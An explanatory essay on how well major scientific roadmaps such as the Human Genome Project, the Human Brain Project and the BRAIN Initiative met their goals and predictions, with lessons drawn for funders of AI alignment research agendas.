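# How well large scientific roadmaps have picked research directions, and what alignment funders can learn from them

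## What a scientific roadmap is and what it means for one to pay off

A scientific roadmap is a public plan that names research directions for a field or program over several years, usually with targets, dates and costs. Funding agencies write some roadmaps and panels of scientists write others, and the spending that follows can reach billions of dollars. One example is the plan for the Human Genome Project, which set out to read the full sequence of human DNA. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and the Department of Energy (DOE) published it in 1990 as *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance*. It lists goals for the first five years in seven areas, many of them with numbers. The agencies wanted large-scale sequencing at 50 cents per base pair (one "letter" of DNA), 10 million base pairs of human DNA sequenced along the way, and about 600 trainees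 a year by the fifth year. They expected to need about $200 million a year for some 15 years.

Writing such a plan means choosing some directions over others. A working group of 15 scientists wrote NIH's *BRAIN 2025* (2014) for the BRAIN Initiative, a US program to develop tools for studying the brain. They focused on circuits of interacting neurons because new technology was changing what researchers could do there, though they granted that circuits are "not the only area of neuroscience worthy of attention". At the NIH director's request, they also added deliverables and timelines, which outsiders can check later.

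A roadmap is also a request for money, which encourages bigger promises. The BRAIN working group wrote that new treatments for brain diseases were "likely to emerge" in the longer term. When NIH announced the report, which called for $4.5 billion in new federal funding over ten years, NIH director Francis Collins said that the effort would bring "new treatments and even cures", leaving out both the hedge and the longer timescale. The working group also admitted that it had not done a detailed cost analysis, so the $4.5 billion was a rough estimate.

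Competition for a large prize gives applicants another reason to overpromise. The Human Brain Project, a ten-year European program to model the brain in computers, was one of two winners in a European Commission contest with four runners-up. In *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, the neuroscientists Frégnac and Laurent (2014) recalled that they and others had joined because another chance on that scale seemed unlikely, though they did not agree with "certain promises used to sell it". Even if every applicant is honest, a funder who picks the most impressive proposal will tend to choose applicants who overestimated what they could do. The headline promise of a funded roadmap is therefore probably too high on average.

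AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Teams bring funders of this work research agendas, which are plans of linked problems with a case for why solving them would matter. The funders then have to decide how much to spend now on a large promise that nobody can check for years. Older scientific programs show how such promises turned out.

### Five programs that differ in kind

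| Program | Dates | Sponsor | Approximate cost | Who chose the directions | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | 1990–2003 | NIH and DOE, with partners abroad | $3 billion planned | A National Academy of Sciences committee, then the two agencies | The human DNA sequence, as a basis for new medicine |
| Human Brain Project | 2013–2023 | European Commission | €1.19 billion planned, €607 million at the end | The project's leaders, whose proposal won a competition | Understanding the brain by modelling it in a computer |
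| BRAIN Initiative | Since 2013 | NIH, with other US agencies | $4.5 billion requested for 2016–2025 | An expert working group convened by NIH | Tools that show brain circuits in action |
| DARPA (Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency) | Since 1958 | US Defense Department | $4.3 billion in fiscal year 2026 | Individual program managers | New technology for national security |
| Decadal surveys of astronomy and space science | Since 1964, about every ten years | NASA and other US science agencies | No research budget of their own; the largest missions they rank cost billions | Committees of scientists under the US National Academies | The best science for the money available |

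The cost figures are less precise than they look. The yearly figures in DOE's *Budget* add up to about $3.7 billion of US spending on the genome project from 1990 to 2003, before adjusting for inflation. DOE also cautions that the often-quoted $3 billion covers a wide range of work, including studies of mice, flies and yeast, new instruments, computing and ethics. Sequencing human DNA took only a small fraction of the budget, according to DOE.

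McGill's *The Human Brain Project winner of the largest European scientific funding competition* gives an estimate of €1.19 billion for the project at selection. Frégnac and Laurent pointed out that the European Commission backed only about half of the advertised sum, and that scientists would have to raise the rest from national, regional and private funders. The final figure is €607 million, but the project's account differs from the official review on what that includes. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, an expert panel's review for the Commission (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), describes all of it as EU funding, while the project's own *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* includes partner contributions.

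Anyone who scores a program against its roadmap also has to check whether the funder followed it. BRAIN's $4.5 billion was a request, and Congress decides the funding each year. NIH's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* shows that the total fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that one of the program's two funding streams was due to end with fiscal year 2026. The genome project also received less than planned in its early years. DOE reported in 1993 that Congress had never appropriated the yearly sum the planners had assumed.

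A bigger obstacle to comparison is that these are five different sorts of thing. The genome project had one main endpoint. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which ran the NIH's share of the work, calls the first sequence of the human genome the project's "signature goal" in *Human Genome Project*. People can argue about how complete a sequence has to be, but they are still judging the project by the same endpoint.

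The two brain programs were far broader. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists six computing platforms and thirteen subprojects for the opening phase of the Human Brain Project alone. It gives the aim as understanding the brain and "ultimately" emulating its computational capabilities. The BRAIN working group set seven goals and hoped above all for a comprehensive, mechanistic understanding of mental function. It is hard to say what observation would show whether neuroscientists have reached that understanding.

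A success rate of "so many out of five" across the table would be meaningless because the entries need different measures of success. DARPA is an agency with six technical offices and no single roadmap to score. It says its office leaders and program managers run a constantly changing portfolio of programs, so the sensible measure is the share of programs that worked. A decadal survey is a ranked list written by a committee that does not carry it out. Agencies and Congress decide what to build, so one can judge a survey by whether they followed the ranking and whether the top items deserved their rank.

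### Four senses of paying off

People use "success" to mean at least four things. *Delivery* means the program produced what it planned to, such as a map, a database or a telescope. *Uptake* means people outside the program use what it produced. *Benefit* means the result served the stated purpose of the spending, such as better treatments or major discoveries. *Added value* is the part of the benefit that would have come later or not at all without the program. It is easy to show delivery and then talk as if that showed added value.

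Suppose a government spends €400 million over ten years to measure 50,000 candidate battery materials, with the aim of making electricity storage cheaper. The team finishes on time with 52,000 materials measured, and 3,000 laboratories and companies use the database. One manufacturer finds a compound in it that saves electricity customers €60 million a year for fifteen years, or €900 million in all. But a company abroad was already testing the same family of compounds and would have put the same battery on sale eight months later. If the database produced no other benefits, the program added only eight months of savings, which is €40 million, or a tenth of its cost.

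A program may also pay off despite missing all its targets, for example by producing an instrument that nobody else would have built for a decade.

Delivery is the easiest of the four to check, because anyone can compare the plan with the product. Added value is the hardest, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the program. Researchers estimate this using a comparison group of similar projects, people or genes that the program did not affect. When NIH staff evaluated their own grants in *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience, 2014-2023*, a reviewer worried that the results might not reflect anything special about BRAIN and asked for a funded comparison group. The staff added one made up of standard NIH research grants from outside the initiative. This improved the evaluation, but it still leaves open whether the scientists who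 won BRAIN grants would have done unusually well on any grant.

Comparing grants, or counting a project's own papers and software, can miss some of the project's effects. For example, Frégnac and Laurent wrote that many scientists feared the Human Brain Project would draw money away from basic research, which would count against its added value. They also thought the project had spurred the United States and China to start well-funded brain programs of their own, which might count in its favour.

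### Why looking back misleads

Past programs are the only evidence available, and the biases in that evidence mostly make roadmaps look better than they are. One reason is that people remember the famous successes. When critics attacked the Human Brain Project in 2014, its supporters answered that biologists had once attacked the genome project too, and had been proved wrong. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the comparison failed because the genome project had well-defined goals and mostly technological obstacles.

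Even a good comparison with one success is weak evidence about a new program's chances. Estimating those chances requires a *base rate*, the share of comparable past projects that succeeded, calculated from a list that includes forgotten projects. The five cases in the table can't provide one because they were chosen partly for their fame. A base rate also depends on which projects count as comparable, and the dispute over the Human Brain Project was partly about that.

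The people who run or fund programs also evaluate them. NHGRI, the genome project's own agency, announced in April 2003 that the project had "met or surpassed" all its goals. The European Commission funded the Human Brain Project and commissioned its ten-year assessment. The panel members were outside experts, but the head of the responsible department wrote an admiring foreword. Insiders can be right, and they usually have the best data, but they have a stake in the answer and often choose the criteria.

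A roadmap can be judged against several sets of goals, because planners revise them. According to DOE, the genome project's managers revised their first five-year plan in 1993, two years early, because of unexpected progress, and wrote another in 1998. The Human Brain Project's board changed its objectives within a year of the launch, over loud protest. The BRAIN working group expected revision from the start, warning that parts of its report would almost certainly be obsolete within several years. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative* (Mott, Gordon and Koroshetz, 2018), written by three NIH officials, described a formal review of the priorities, which led to NIH's *BRAIN 2.0* (2019). NIH has since picked directions again, as four "innovation domains", in its *BRAIN Research Roadmap Innovation Domains* (2025).

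Most of these changes are good management, since a ten-year plan that nobody revised would be worse. But they leave a later reviewer with several sets of goals to choose from. In the body of their assessment, Pipa and colleagues quote the Human Brain Project's original aim, which was to build a computing infrastructure for a global research effort, "and ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". Their executive summary gives only the infrastructure as the specific objective. *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, published in Scientific American as the project was ending, gives the goal as understanding the brain by modelling it in a computer. The infrastructure was in the plan from the beginning, so the panel didn't invent that goal. Still, the project can get very different marks depending on whether it is graded as a software platform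 or as an attempt to model the brain.

Whether a roadmap appears to have paid off also depends on when it is reviewed. Pipa and colleagues completed their manuscript in July 2024, ten months after the Human Brain Project ended, when a clinical trial of the project's epilepsy model had yet to report. Medical promises can take much longer than that to test. In 1990 NIH and DOE wrote that the genome project would help doctors to understand "and eventually treat" many of more than 4,000 genetic diseases, a promise with no deadline. An early review will mostly measure delivery, because there has been little time for benefits to appear. Benefits can be measured in a later review, but by then thousands of other people will have worked on the same diseases with other funding and tools, making the program's own contribution harder to identify.

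## Written goals and predictions scored after their dates: the Human Genome Project

The most direct way to judge a roadmap is to wait until its dates have passed and compare it with what happened. The Human Genome Project is a good first case because its planners set numerical targets for most of their mapping and sequencing goals. The project's best-known leader also made dated predictions about medicine, which are much harder to score.

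### Goals for maps and sequence

Three of the project's leaders published a table of goals and results in the journal *Science* in April 2003, the month the project ended. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Goals* gives the same figures with definitions of the units.

| Area | Goal | Result | Date of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic map | 600 to 1,500 markers | 3,000 markers | September 1994 |
| Physical map | 30,000 landmarks | 52,000 landmarks | October 1998 |
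| Finished sequence | 95% of the gene-containing part, at 99.99% accuracy | 99% of that part, at the same accuracy | April 2003 |
| Sequencing speed | 500 million bases a year | Over 1,400 million bases a year | November 2002 |
| Sequencing cost | Under $0.25 per finished base | Under $0.09 per finished base | November 2002 |
| Mapped variants | 100,000 | 3.7 million | February 2003 |
| DNA copies of active genes | Full-length copies (no number) | 15,000 full-length copies | March 2003 |
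| Other species | Complete genomes of a bacterium, a yeast, a roundworm and a fruit fly | All four, plus drafts of several others | April 2003 |
| New laboratory methods | Methods that work on a genome-wide scale (no number) | Four methods, including DNA microarrays | 1994 to 2002 |

The maps were meant to show researchers where a piece of DNA belongs in the genome. A genetic map gives the order of markers, which are places where people's DNA differs. Geneticists work out the distance between two markers from how often parents pass them on together, and measure it in centimorgans, each roughly a million base pairs. The plan's goal was a marker every 2 to 5 centimorgans, or between 600 and 1,500 markers across the genome's 3 billion base pairs. The physical map's landmarks are short stretches of DNA that occur only once in the genome. With 30,000 of them, researchers would have one about every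 100,000 base pairs.

Finished sequence is 99.99% accurate, with at most one error in 10,000 bases. Finishing 3 billion bases would take six years and cost $750 million at the planned speed and price, but just over two years and $270 million at the rates the laboratories had reached by late 2002. The variants are single-letter DNA differences between people, which occur about once every 300 bases.

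The project beat every numerical target in the table, often by a lot, which is strong evidence that it delivered. But project leaders chose which goals to list, and the table omits the 1990 plan's target for trainees. The two goals without numbers could hardly have been missed, since almost any new method or set of gene copies would have met them. The result for variants was 37 times the target, which suggests that the planners had little idea how fast that work would go.

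The table also omits planned dates, so it doesn't show whether the work was on time. Collins, Doudna, Lander and colleagues (2021), in *Human Molecular Genetics and Genomics*, wrote that the project finished more than two years ahead of schedule, counting from the original 15-year timetable. The 1998 plan had moved the deadline up to the end of 2003, which the project beat by about eight months. The date of a result can also be uncertain. Collins and colleagues put the completion of the physical mapping goals in 1995, three years before the date in the official table.

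### Whether revision made the test easier

The 2003 table mostly lists the project's final goals, as revised in 1993 and 1998. A revision prompted by unexpectedly fast progress, like the one in 1993, should make targets harder, and the sequencing targets did get harder. The target cost fell from 50 cents per base in the 1990 plan to 25 cents in the final goals, and the target output rose from 10 million bases over five years to 500 million a year. The mapping targets hardly changed, because the 1990 plan already included genetic markers 2 to 5 centimorgans apart and physical landmarks about every 100,000 base pairs. Scoring the project against its 1990 targets would therefore show a bigger success than the official table does.

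Targets set later in a project are easier to forecast. The target for variants first appeared in the 1998 plan, when the planners had eight years of experience and only five years left to predict. Meeting such a target shows that a team can forecast its own work a few years ahead, but it is weaker evidence that anyone in 1990 could forecast 13 years ahead.

The project's final test for completeness was easier to meet than its stated goal. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *U.S. Human Genome Project Research Goals* lists the complete sequence of the bases in human DNA as one of the project's primary goals. The target in the table was 95% of the "gene-containing part", which excluded long, highly repetitive stretches, mainly around the middle of each chromosome and on the short arms of several. The machines of the time read DNA in short pieces, and researchers couldn't tell where each piece belonged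 when thousands looked nearly the same.

About 8% of the genome was still missing or unreliable in 2003. The Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium filled in these regions in 2022, using machines that read much longer pieces of DNA, and completed the Y chromosome in 2023. The 2022 sequence added nearly 200 million base pairs, containing about 100 genes predicted to code for proteins, out of roughly 20,000 in the genome. So the 2003 sequence gave most users nearly all the genes they wanted, but the literal goal of a complete sequence took another two decades.

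### Two verdicts on the medical promises

The politicians who announced the first draft of the sequence in June 2000 talked mostly about medicine. President Clinton said that genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". According to the 2025 essay *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine*, Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, expected a revolution with implications beyond those of antibiotics. Neither man gave a date, so nobody can prove their predictions wrong.

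In the early 2000s, Francis Collins, who ran NHGRI from 1993 to 2008, listed six predictions for 2010. In *Has the revolution arrived?* (Collins, 2010), he copied the list from an old slide file and judged that all six had come true, "with some caveats".

Nine years later, the medical researchers Joyner and Paneth (2019) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Promises, promises, and precision medicine*, they identified six ways that Collins, in a lecture published in 1999, had expected the genome project to change medicine. They argued that all six had disappointed.

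| Subject | Collins's prediction for 2010, which he judged true | Joyner and Paneth's verdict on the 1999 lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic tests | Predictive tests for a dozen conditions | Useful for a few strong variants, such as BRCA in breast cancer |
| Prevention | Ways to reduce the risk of several of those conditions | No evidence that learning their genetic risk makes people change their behaviour |
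| Everyday practice | Many primary-care providers begin to practise genetic medicine | |
| Embryo testing | Widely available, with fierce debate about its limits | |
| Law | A US ban on genetic discrimination | |
| Access | Still unequal, especially in the developing world | |
| Causes of common diseases | | Hundreds of variants, which together explain little |
| Matching drugs to patients' genes | | Niche uses only |
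| Gene therapy | | Promising for some rare diseases, with no success in common ones |
| New drugs | | Few from large genetic studies |

The lists have only two subjects in common, so the two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Even on those subjects, the standards differ: Collins predicted that tests would be available, while Joyner and Paneth asked whether doctors learned anything new from them. They cited evidence that genetic scores add little to the usual ways of estimating the risk of coronary heart disease. The verdicts could both be correct, because a test can be widely available and still be of little use.

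Several of Collins's predictions were so vague that they could hardly have failed. Whatever happened, someone in 2010 would probably have been able to say that "many" doctors had "begun" to practise genetic medicine, or that people were fiercely debating embryo testing. Access was already unequal when he predicted that it would remain so. Only two predictions could clearly have been wrong. One was the dozen tests, which at least specified a number. The other was the ban on genetic discrimination, which Congress passed in 2008 for health insurance and employment. This prediction about legislation was the clearest success on the list.

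Despite his perfect score, Collins gave a sober account of medicine in 2010. He named some real advances, including new cancer drugs and a genetic test that shows which women with breast cancer need chemotherapy. But he called the consequences for clinical medicine "modest" so far, and granted that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. His list of predictions was a poor test of the main hoped-for benefit, because every prediction could come true while that benefit was still missing.

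Collins made other predictions around the time of the draft sequence, and GEN, a biotechnology magazine, looked back at them in 2021. One was that gene therapy would succeed for a few conditions by 2010. It is not among the six he graded, and GEN reported that it came true late, with US approvals in 2017 and 2019. When a well-known scientist makes many predictions over several years, a reviewer's choice among them can decide the score, even if nobody picked the easier ones on purpose.

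That applies to his critics too. Joyner and Paneth were arguing that NIH should spend less on genomics, and they sometimes applied a stricter test than the original claim required. For example, they found no effect of the genome project on life expectancy or any other measure of public health, but none of Collins's six predictions for 2010 included one.

Their case is stronger where they test specific predictions. In the 1999 lecture, Collins imagined a young smoker in 2010 who learns that his genes raise his risk of lung cancer sixfold, and quits. By 2019, they wrote, nobody had found a gene with an effect that large, and a meta-analysis of 18 studies did not support the idea that people change their behaviour when they learn their genetic risk. They noted that smoking itself raises the risk at least twentyfold, which the young man had apparently ignored. They also quoted Collins as saying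 in 2000 that a "complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" might come in another 15 or 20 years. He qualified this with "perhaps", but it was a prediction with a timeframe, and it was wrong.

One of their verdicts soon went out of date. They wrote that the new gene-based drugs for cystic fibrosis, an inherited lung disease, had modest effects at a huge cost. Later in 2019 US regulators approved a much more effective combination. In January 2021 Collins and colleagues wrote that safe and effective targeted drugs were available for 90% of people with the disease. A reviewer would have scored the same promise differently in 2021 than in 2018.

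### The predictions for 2020 and later

Collins had also made predictions for 2020, 2030 and 2040, and GEN asked specialists about some of them. For 2020 he had expected doctors to check how a patient's genes would affect a drug before prescribing it. Mary Relling of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, which does this routinely, said such testing "remains relatively rare" elsewhere. GEN counted the prediction as partly right, but it was wrong as a description of ordinary medical care in 2020.

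Collins also predicted that cancer therapy would target the molecular fingerprint of each type of tumour. Oncologists now choose some drugs for breast, lung and colorectal cancer this way, and the oncologist Jesse Salk thought the prediction was more accurate than Collins probably realized. But Joyner and Paneth cited a randomized trial in which patients did no better when doctors chose their treatment by sequencing the tumour. The prediction didn't specify a share of patients or a gain in survival, so people can cite the drugs as evidence that it came true or the trial as evidence that it didn't.

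The clearest miss was a prediction that was too cautious. Collins expected the cost of sequencing a person's genome to fall below $1,000 by 2030, but Illumina, which makes sequencing machines, said that it had reached that price in 2014. In his 2010 article he had brought the date forward to within three to five years, which was about right. He also predicted in that article that better technology would probably uncover much of the "missing heritability", the inherited part of disease risk that known variants fail to explain. That was too hopeful for common diseases. Nine years later, Joyner and Paneth still found that known variants explained only a small fraction of the differences in who gets them.

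GEN concluded that his predictions looked "fairly accurate overall". But it had picked which ones to discuss, and four of the six specialists who judged them had founded or were running biotechnology companies. The head of a gene therapy company judged the prediction for 2040, that gene therapies and gene-based drugs will exist for most diseases, and was optimistic about it.

Denny and Collins wrote in *Precision Medicine in 2030* (2021) that precision medicine, which fits care to a person's genes, surroundings and habits, would "continue to transform healthcare in the coming decade". That decade ends at least ten years after the date Collins suggested in 2000 for a complete transformation.

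By 2026, genomic medicine had done most for rare genetic diseases, the subject of the 1990 plan's medical promise. Collins and colleagues reported that by 2021 researchers had found the genes responsible for more than 5,000 of these diseases, which lets doctors diagnose many patients they once could not have. Treatment has advanced much more slowly. Collins and colleagues admitted that developing a drug for each disease can take decades and "doesn't scale well" to thousands of disorders.

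Gene editing may change that. In late 2023, British and US regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia reported that they had treated a baby with an editing drug designed for his mutation alone. As GEN pointed out, Collins's predictions had not mentioned genome editing, whose most important tool, CRISPR, dates from 2012. For common diseases, which affect far more people, the gap between the promises made in 2000 and ordinary care was still large.

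### A larger sample from Japan

A few dozen predictions by one enthusiast can't give a base rate, but Japan has a far bigger collection. Roughly every five years since 1971, its government has asked experts to predict when particular advances will arrive, looking 30 years ahead. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts fill in a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and answer again, so that opinions tend to converge. The first five surveys, up to 1992, contain 4,320 topics, though many appear in more than one survey.

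*Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that about 70% of those topics had come true at least partly by the end of 2009. Yokoo worked at the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), the government body that ran the later surveys. Expert panels that NISTEP had gathered for its newest survey scored the topics. The 70% figure depends heavily on counting topics that came true only partly. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results for each set of topics about 20 years after its survey.

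| Survey | Year of scoring | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 2nd (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 3rd (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 4th (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 5th (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

On average across the five surveys, only 19% of topics had fully come true. This partly understates the forecasters' accuracy, because the surveys looked 30 years ahead and some topics weren't due yet. The drop from 28% to 10% may reflect a change in topics rather than worse forecasting. The institute found that later surveys contained more topics about technologies coming into wide use. Such topics depend on social conditions and are hard to score, so the panels often rated them "partly" realized.

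The panel's "partly realized" rating could also be generous. In the 1992 survey, experts expected scientists to clarify the link between thought and the activity of neurons by 2018. The panel rated this topic partly realized in 2009, so Yokoo lists it among 13 topics that came true more than five years early, all of them only partly. When the BRAIN Initiative began four years later, its greatest hope was still to achieve much the same thing.

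The 70% figure does not measure the accuracy of dates. The panels did not compare forecast years with actual years, because it is often hard to say exactly when something came true. Yokoo's examples show large errors in both directions. In 1977 experts expected a practical way to stop cancer from spreading by 1993. Each later survey in her list gave a later date, and the 2009 survey predicted general clinical use by 2032. Just before the announcement of Dolly the sheep in 1997, experts expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. Yokoo blames the Delphi method for misses like this one, because a survey that reports the middle answer hides the few people who see a breakthrough coming.

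Topics could also become less demanding from one survey to the next, much as the genome project's "complete sequence" did. The 1987 and 1992 surveys forecast large amorphous silicon solar cells that would turn more than 20% of sunlight into electricity. In 2009 the panel scored that forecast as unrealized. The new survey then covered low-cost thin-film cells with the same efficiency, made of any material.

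A later survey, the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), covered 1,596 topics, mostly from the surveys of 1997 and 2001. Researchers first looked for evidence such as press releases and news reports, then questioned experts about the unclear cases and held a final review. They again found that about 70% of the topics had come true at least partly, even though the sample included 147 topics from 1992 that earlier panels had scored as unrealized.

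The rate also varied by field. NISTEP found more full successes in information and communications than in transport and energy, where progress depends on large, coordinated plans. It concluded that people should review larger plans more often.

Funders should be careful about reusing the 70%, because the topics describe things that might happen anywhere in the world, whoever does or funds the work. A team that promises to produce a particular result itself by a particular date is claiming much more. For a promise like that, the 19% may be a better first guess, though it isn't a success rate for funded projects either.

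### How much to credit to the project

These scores can show whether the project met its goals and whether its dated predictions were accurate, but not how much of the progress was due to the project. Collins wrote that his laboratory and several others spent years and an estimated $50 million to find the cystic fibrosis gene, which they did in 1989, and that by 2010 a good graduate student with a sequencer and internet access could do it in a few days. But computers, the internet and laboratory equipment would have improved over those two decades without the project, so the comparison overstates its contribution.

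The fall in sequencing costs raises the same difficulty. Collins put it at about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009, and most of it came after the project ended, as companies competed to sell faster machines. The project had created much of their market, and NHGRI kept funding research into cheaper methods. How much costs would have fallen without the project or NHGRI's later funding is a matter of judgement.

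Even the best medical example, the successful cystic fibrosis drugs, is hard to credit to the project, because they grew out of the discovery of the gene in 1989, a year before the project started. The company Celera also published its own draft of the genome in the same month of 2001 as the public project, partly using the project's data. Without the public project, scientists might have waited only a few years or many for a sequence that anyone could use freely, and comparing the project's results with its goals doesn't show which.

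## Expert reviews: the Human Brain Project and the BRAIN Initiative

The genome project had numerical targets that anyone could check, but there is no comparable test of whether scientists have understood the brain. For goals like that, funders usually ask a panel of experts to assess the work. A panel can give credit for results that nobody thought to set as targets. But its verdict also depends on who the members are and what they agree to judge, and people who looked closely at the Human Brain Project came to very different conclusions.

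### From a TED talk to a flagship

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project with IBM in 2005. He wanted to begin by simulating a small column of rat cortex, about 100,000 neurons, in as much biological detail as possible. He eventually aimed to simulate a whole human brain, but did not expect to do so soon. Boston University's *Mind over matter* quotes him as saying in 2006 that the project was "probably going to outlive all of us".

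Three years later he gave a much shorter timescale. In a TED talk on July 22, 2009, he said he would simulate the human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, in a computer. "We can do it within 10 years," he told the audience, and promised that a hologram would then talk to them.

The Human Brain Project's founders promised less in writing, though still a great deal. The main goal of their October 2010 proposal was to "pave the way to simulating the complete human brain". They planned to model the brains of rats, mice, cats and monkeys first, and to compare each model's behaviour with measurements from real brains. They thought they would need supercomputers at least a thousand times more powerful than the largest of the day. They also wrote that getting a detailed model to do something as simple as remember the location of a reward would be a major breakthrough.

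The project won its flagship funding in January 2013. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong—and How to Fix It*, published in 2015, traces the competition to politicians who wanted European industry to catch up in computing. A jury of 25 experts picked the winners. At least one juror was a neuroscientist, but the rest came from other fields. The Commission kept their names secret even after the decision, arguing that publicity could harm the jurors' careers and the quality of the procedure. Christoph Ebell, who later became the project's executive director, said Markram had told officials "exactly what they wanted to hear".

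The Human Brain Project may have needed to exaggerate to win its funding. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not part of it, told Scientific American in 2023 that it might not have got the money without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal".

### Protest, mediation and a new objective

The Human Brain Project started in October 2013 with a 30-month first phase. By the following spring, its leaders were planning the second phase. They proposed to drop the subproject on cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces thought and behaviour, along with its 18 laboratories. They also wanted to end research on monkeys and concentrate experiments on human brain scans and atlases.

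Neuroscientists objected in an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). More than 150 people signed it at first, and more than 800 eventually did. They wrote that the project's approach had been too narrow from the beginning, that its leaders were narrowing it further, and that the project was "not on course". They asked for a transparent review of the science and the management. If that failed, they wanted the Commission to spend the money on grants to individual researchers instead. They also threatened to boycott the project, which was serious because outside partners were supposed to raise about half of the budget.

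Markram said the dispute was about how to divide the money and that some neuroscientists were not ready to unite behind a single vision. Science|Business reported in *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014) that Commission officials backed the project's right to set its own research scope but would examine its management.

In September 2014 the project's board set up a mediation committee of 27 scientists from inside and outside the project. The committee reported in March 2015, and all but two of its members agreed with the critics on nearly every point. The committee found that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that divided the money among 112 institutions, and that several board members' own projects had benefited. Markram also belonged to every advisory board while reporting to them. The committee also criticised the project for raising "unrealistic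 expectations" about understanding the brain and treating its diseases.

They recommended fewer activities and concrete objectives that the project could reach in the time available. They also wanted the project to bring back cognitive neuroscience and open part of the budget to outside groups. Days before their report appeared, the Commission released a review by its own panel, whose members it did not name. According to Scientific American, this panel was much less explicit about the governance problems, but it still required changes.

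The board had already voted in February 2015 to disband the three-person executive committee. Representatives of the member states took over the final decisions, and research groups had to reapply for funding every two years. Amunts, Ebell and colleagues, several of whom were running the project at the time, wrote in *The Human Brain Project* (2016) that the objectives "were adjusted" after the first outside review to emphasise infrastructure. They then wrote that the project's primary objective "has been confirmed" as building a European infrastructure for brain science, which made the new emphasis sound like the old plan.

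Ten years to the day after Markram's talk, the science writer Ed Yong checked the prediction in *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019), published in The Atlantic. By then, Markram's Blue Brain Project had published a simulation of about 30,000 rat neurons. Markram told Yong that political resistance had slowed the work but would not stop it, and he did not give a new date. Katrin Amunts, the Human Brain Project's scientific director, said that the idea from the start had been to build a research infrastructure.

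The project ended in September 2023. Of its €607 million, €406 million came from the EU, according to Scientific American.

| Year | Where the aim appears | Aim | Reached by 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Markram's TED talk | Simulate the human brain within ten years | No |
| 2010 | Proposal to the Commission | Build the technologies "needed to simulate and understand the human brain" | In part |
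| 2013 | Grant for the first phase | Use computing to understand the brain "and ultimately to emulate its computational capabilities" | No, but the emulation had no date |
| 2016 | Amunts and colleagues | Build a European infrastructure for brain science | Yes |
| 2024 | Pipa and colleagues | Build an infrastructure that helps researchers collect, share and model brain data | Yes |

Amunts had a point, but the shared computing facilities had gone from a means of simulating the brain in 2010 to the project's main product by 2016. The mediators had asked for achievable objectives, so changing course was sensible. But the Commission had chosen the project for its earlier aims, so success at the later ones is weak evidence that it chose well.

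### The Commission's ten-year assessment

The Commission's Director-General for Communications Networks appointed the final review panel, which consisted of four university professors and a research manager from industry. They worked by consensus, with help from Commission officials. All five had taken part in earlier reviews of the project, so they knew it well but were also grading work they had helped monitor for years.

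Pipa and colleagues list their evidence in an appendix. They used the project's final report and brochures, its regular activity reports, earlier reviews, policy documents and interviews with people in the consortium. They do not mention interviews with laboratories that left the project in 2014, or a survey of neuroscientists who could have used the results but didn't.

The panel concluded that the project had met its objective of building a shared computing infrastructure. This infrastructure, EBRAINS, is an online platform that provides researchers with brain atlases, data, simulation software and access to supercomputers. By the end of the project it offered more than 1,000 datasets and about 160 tools. It had 8,475 users from about 1,500 institutions in September 2023, and later had more than 10,000 users.

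The project had also set itself 15 performance indicators and exceeded its targets on nine. It did best on the number of institutions that used EBRAINS or contributed data and models to it. The panel's summary gives no results for the other six. Indicators that count EBRAINS users can't have been in the original plan, because the project only launched the platform under that name in 2019.

The user numbers are good evidence of uptake, but they are hard to interpret because the headline figure does not separate outside users from scientists inside the project. The project involved more than 500 researchers, and Amunts and colleagues had described its own scientists as the first users of its infrastructure. The brain atlas, one of the most popular tools, may be a better guide to regular use, with about 1,500 different users a month in 2024.

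That atlas is probably the project's most solid scientific product. Researchers cut post-mortem brains into slices 20 micrometres thick, stained the cells and combined the images into three-dimensional maps. Because they used several brains, the atlas shows how each area's position varies between people. It covers more than 200 areas, including six in the prefrontal cortex that nobody had identified before.

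The work on epilepsy also impressed the panel. When drugs don't control a patient's seizures, surgeons can sometimes cure the patient by removing the tissue where the seizures start, but they have to find it first. Viktor Jirsa of Aix-Marseille University and his colleagues build a model of each patient's brain from scans. They divide it into regions, give each region equations that can produce a seizure, and adjust the model until it matches electrical recordings from the patient. They then use the model to estimate where the seizures start. In 2019 they started a trial with 356 patients to test whether this makes surgery more successful.

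In the Human Brain Project's *Spotlights on major achievements* (2023), Jirsa credits the project for the trial, saying that without the project "we would not be in clinical trial today". He is well placed to know what the project added, but he also has an obvious interest in the answer. The panel went further than the evidence allowed. Pipa and colleagues describe the method as "validated" through the trial, but they write in the next sentence that the results are still to come.

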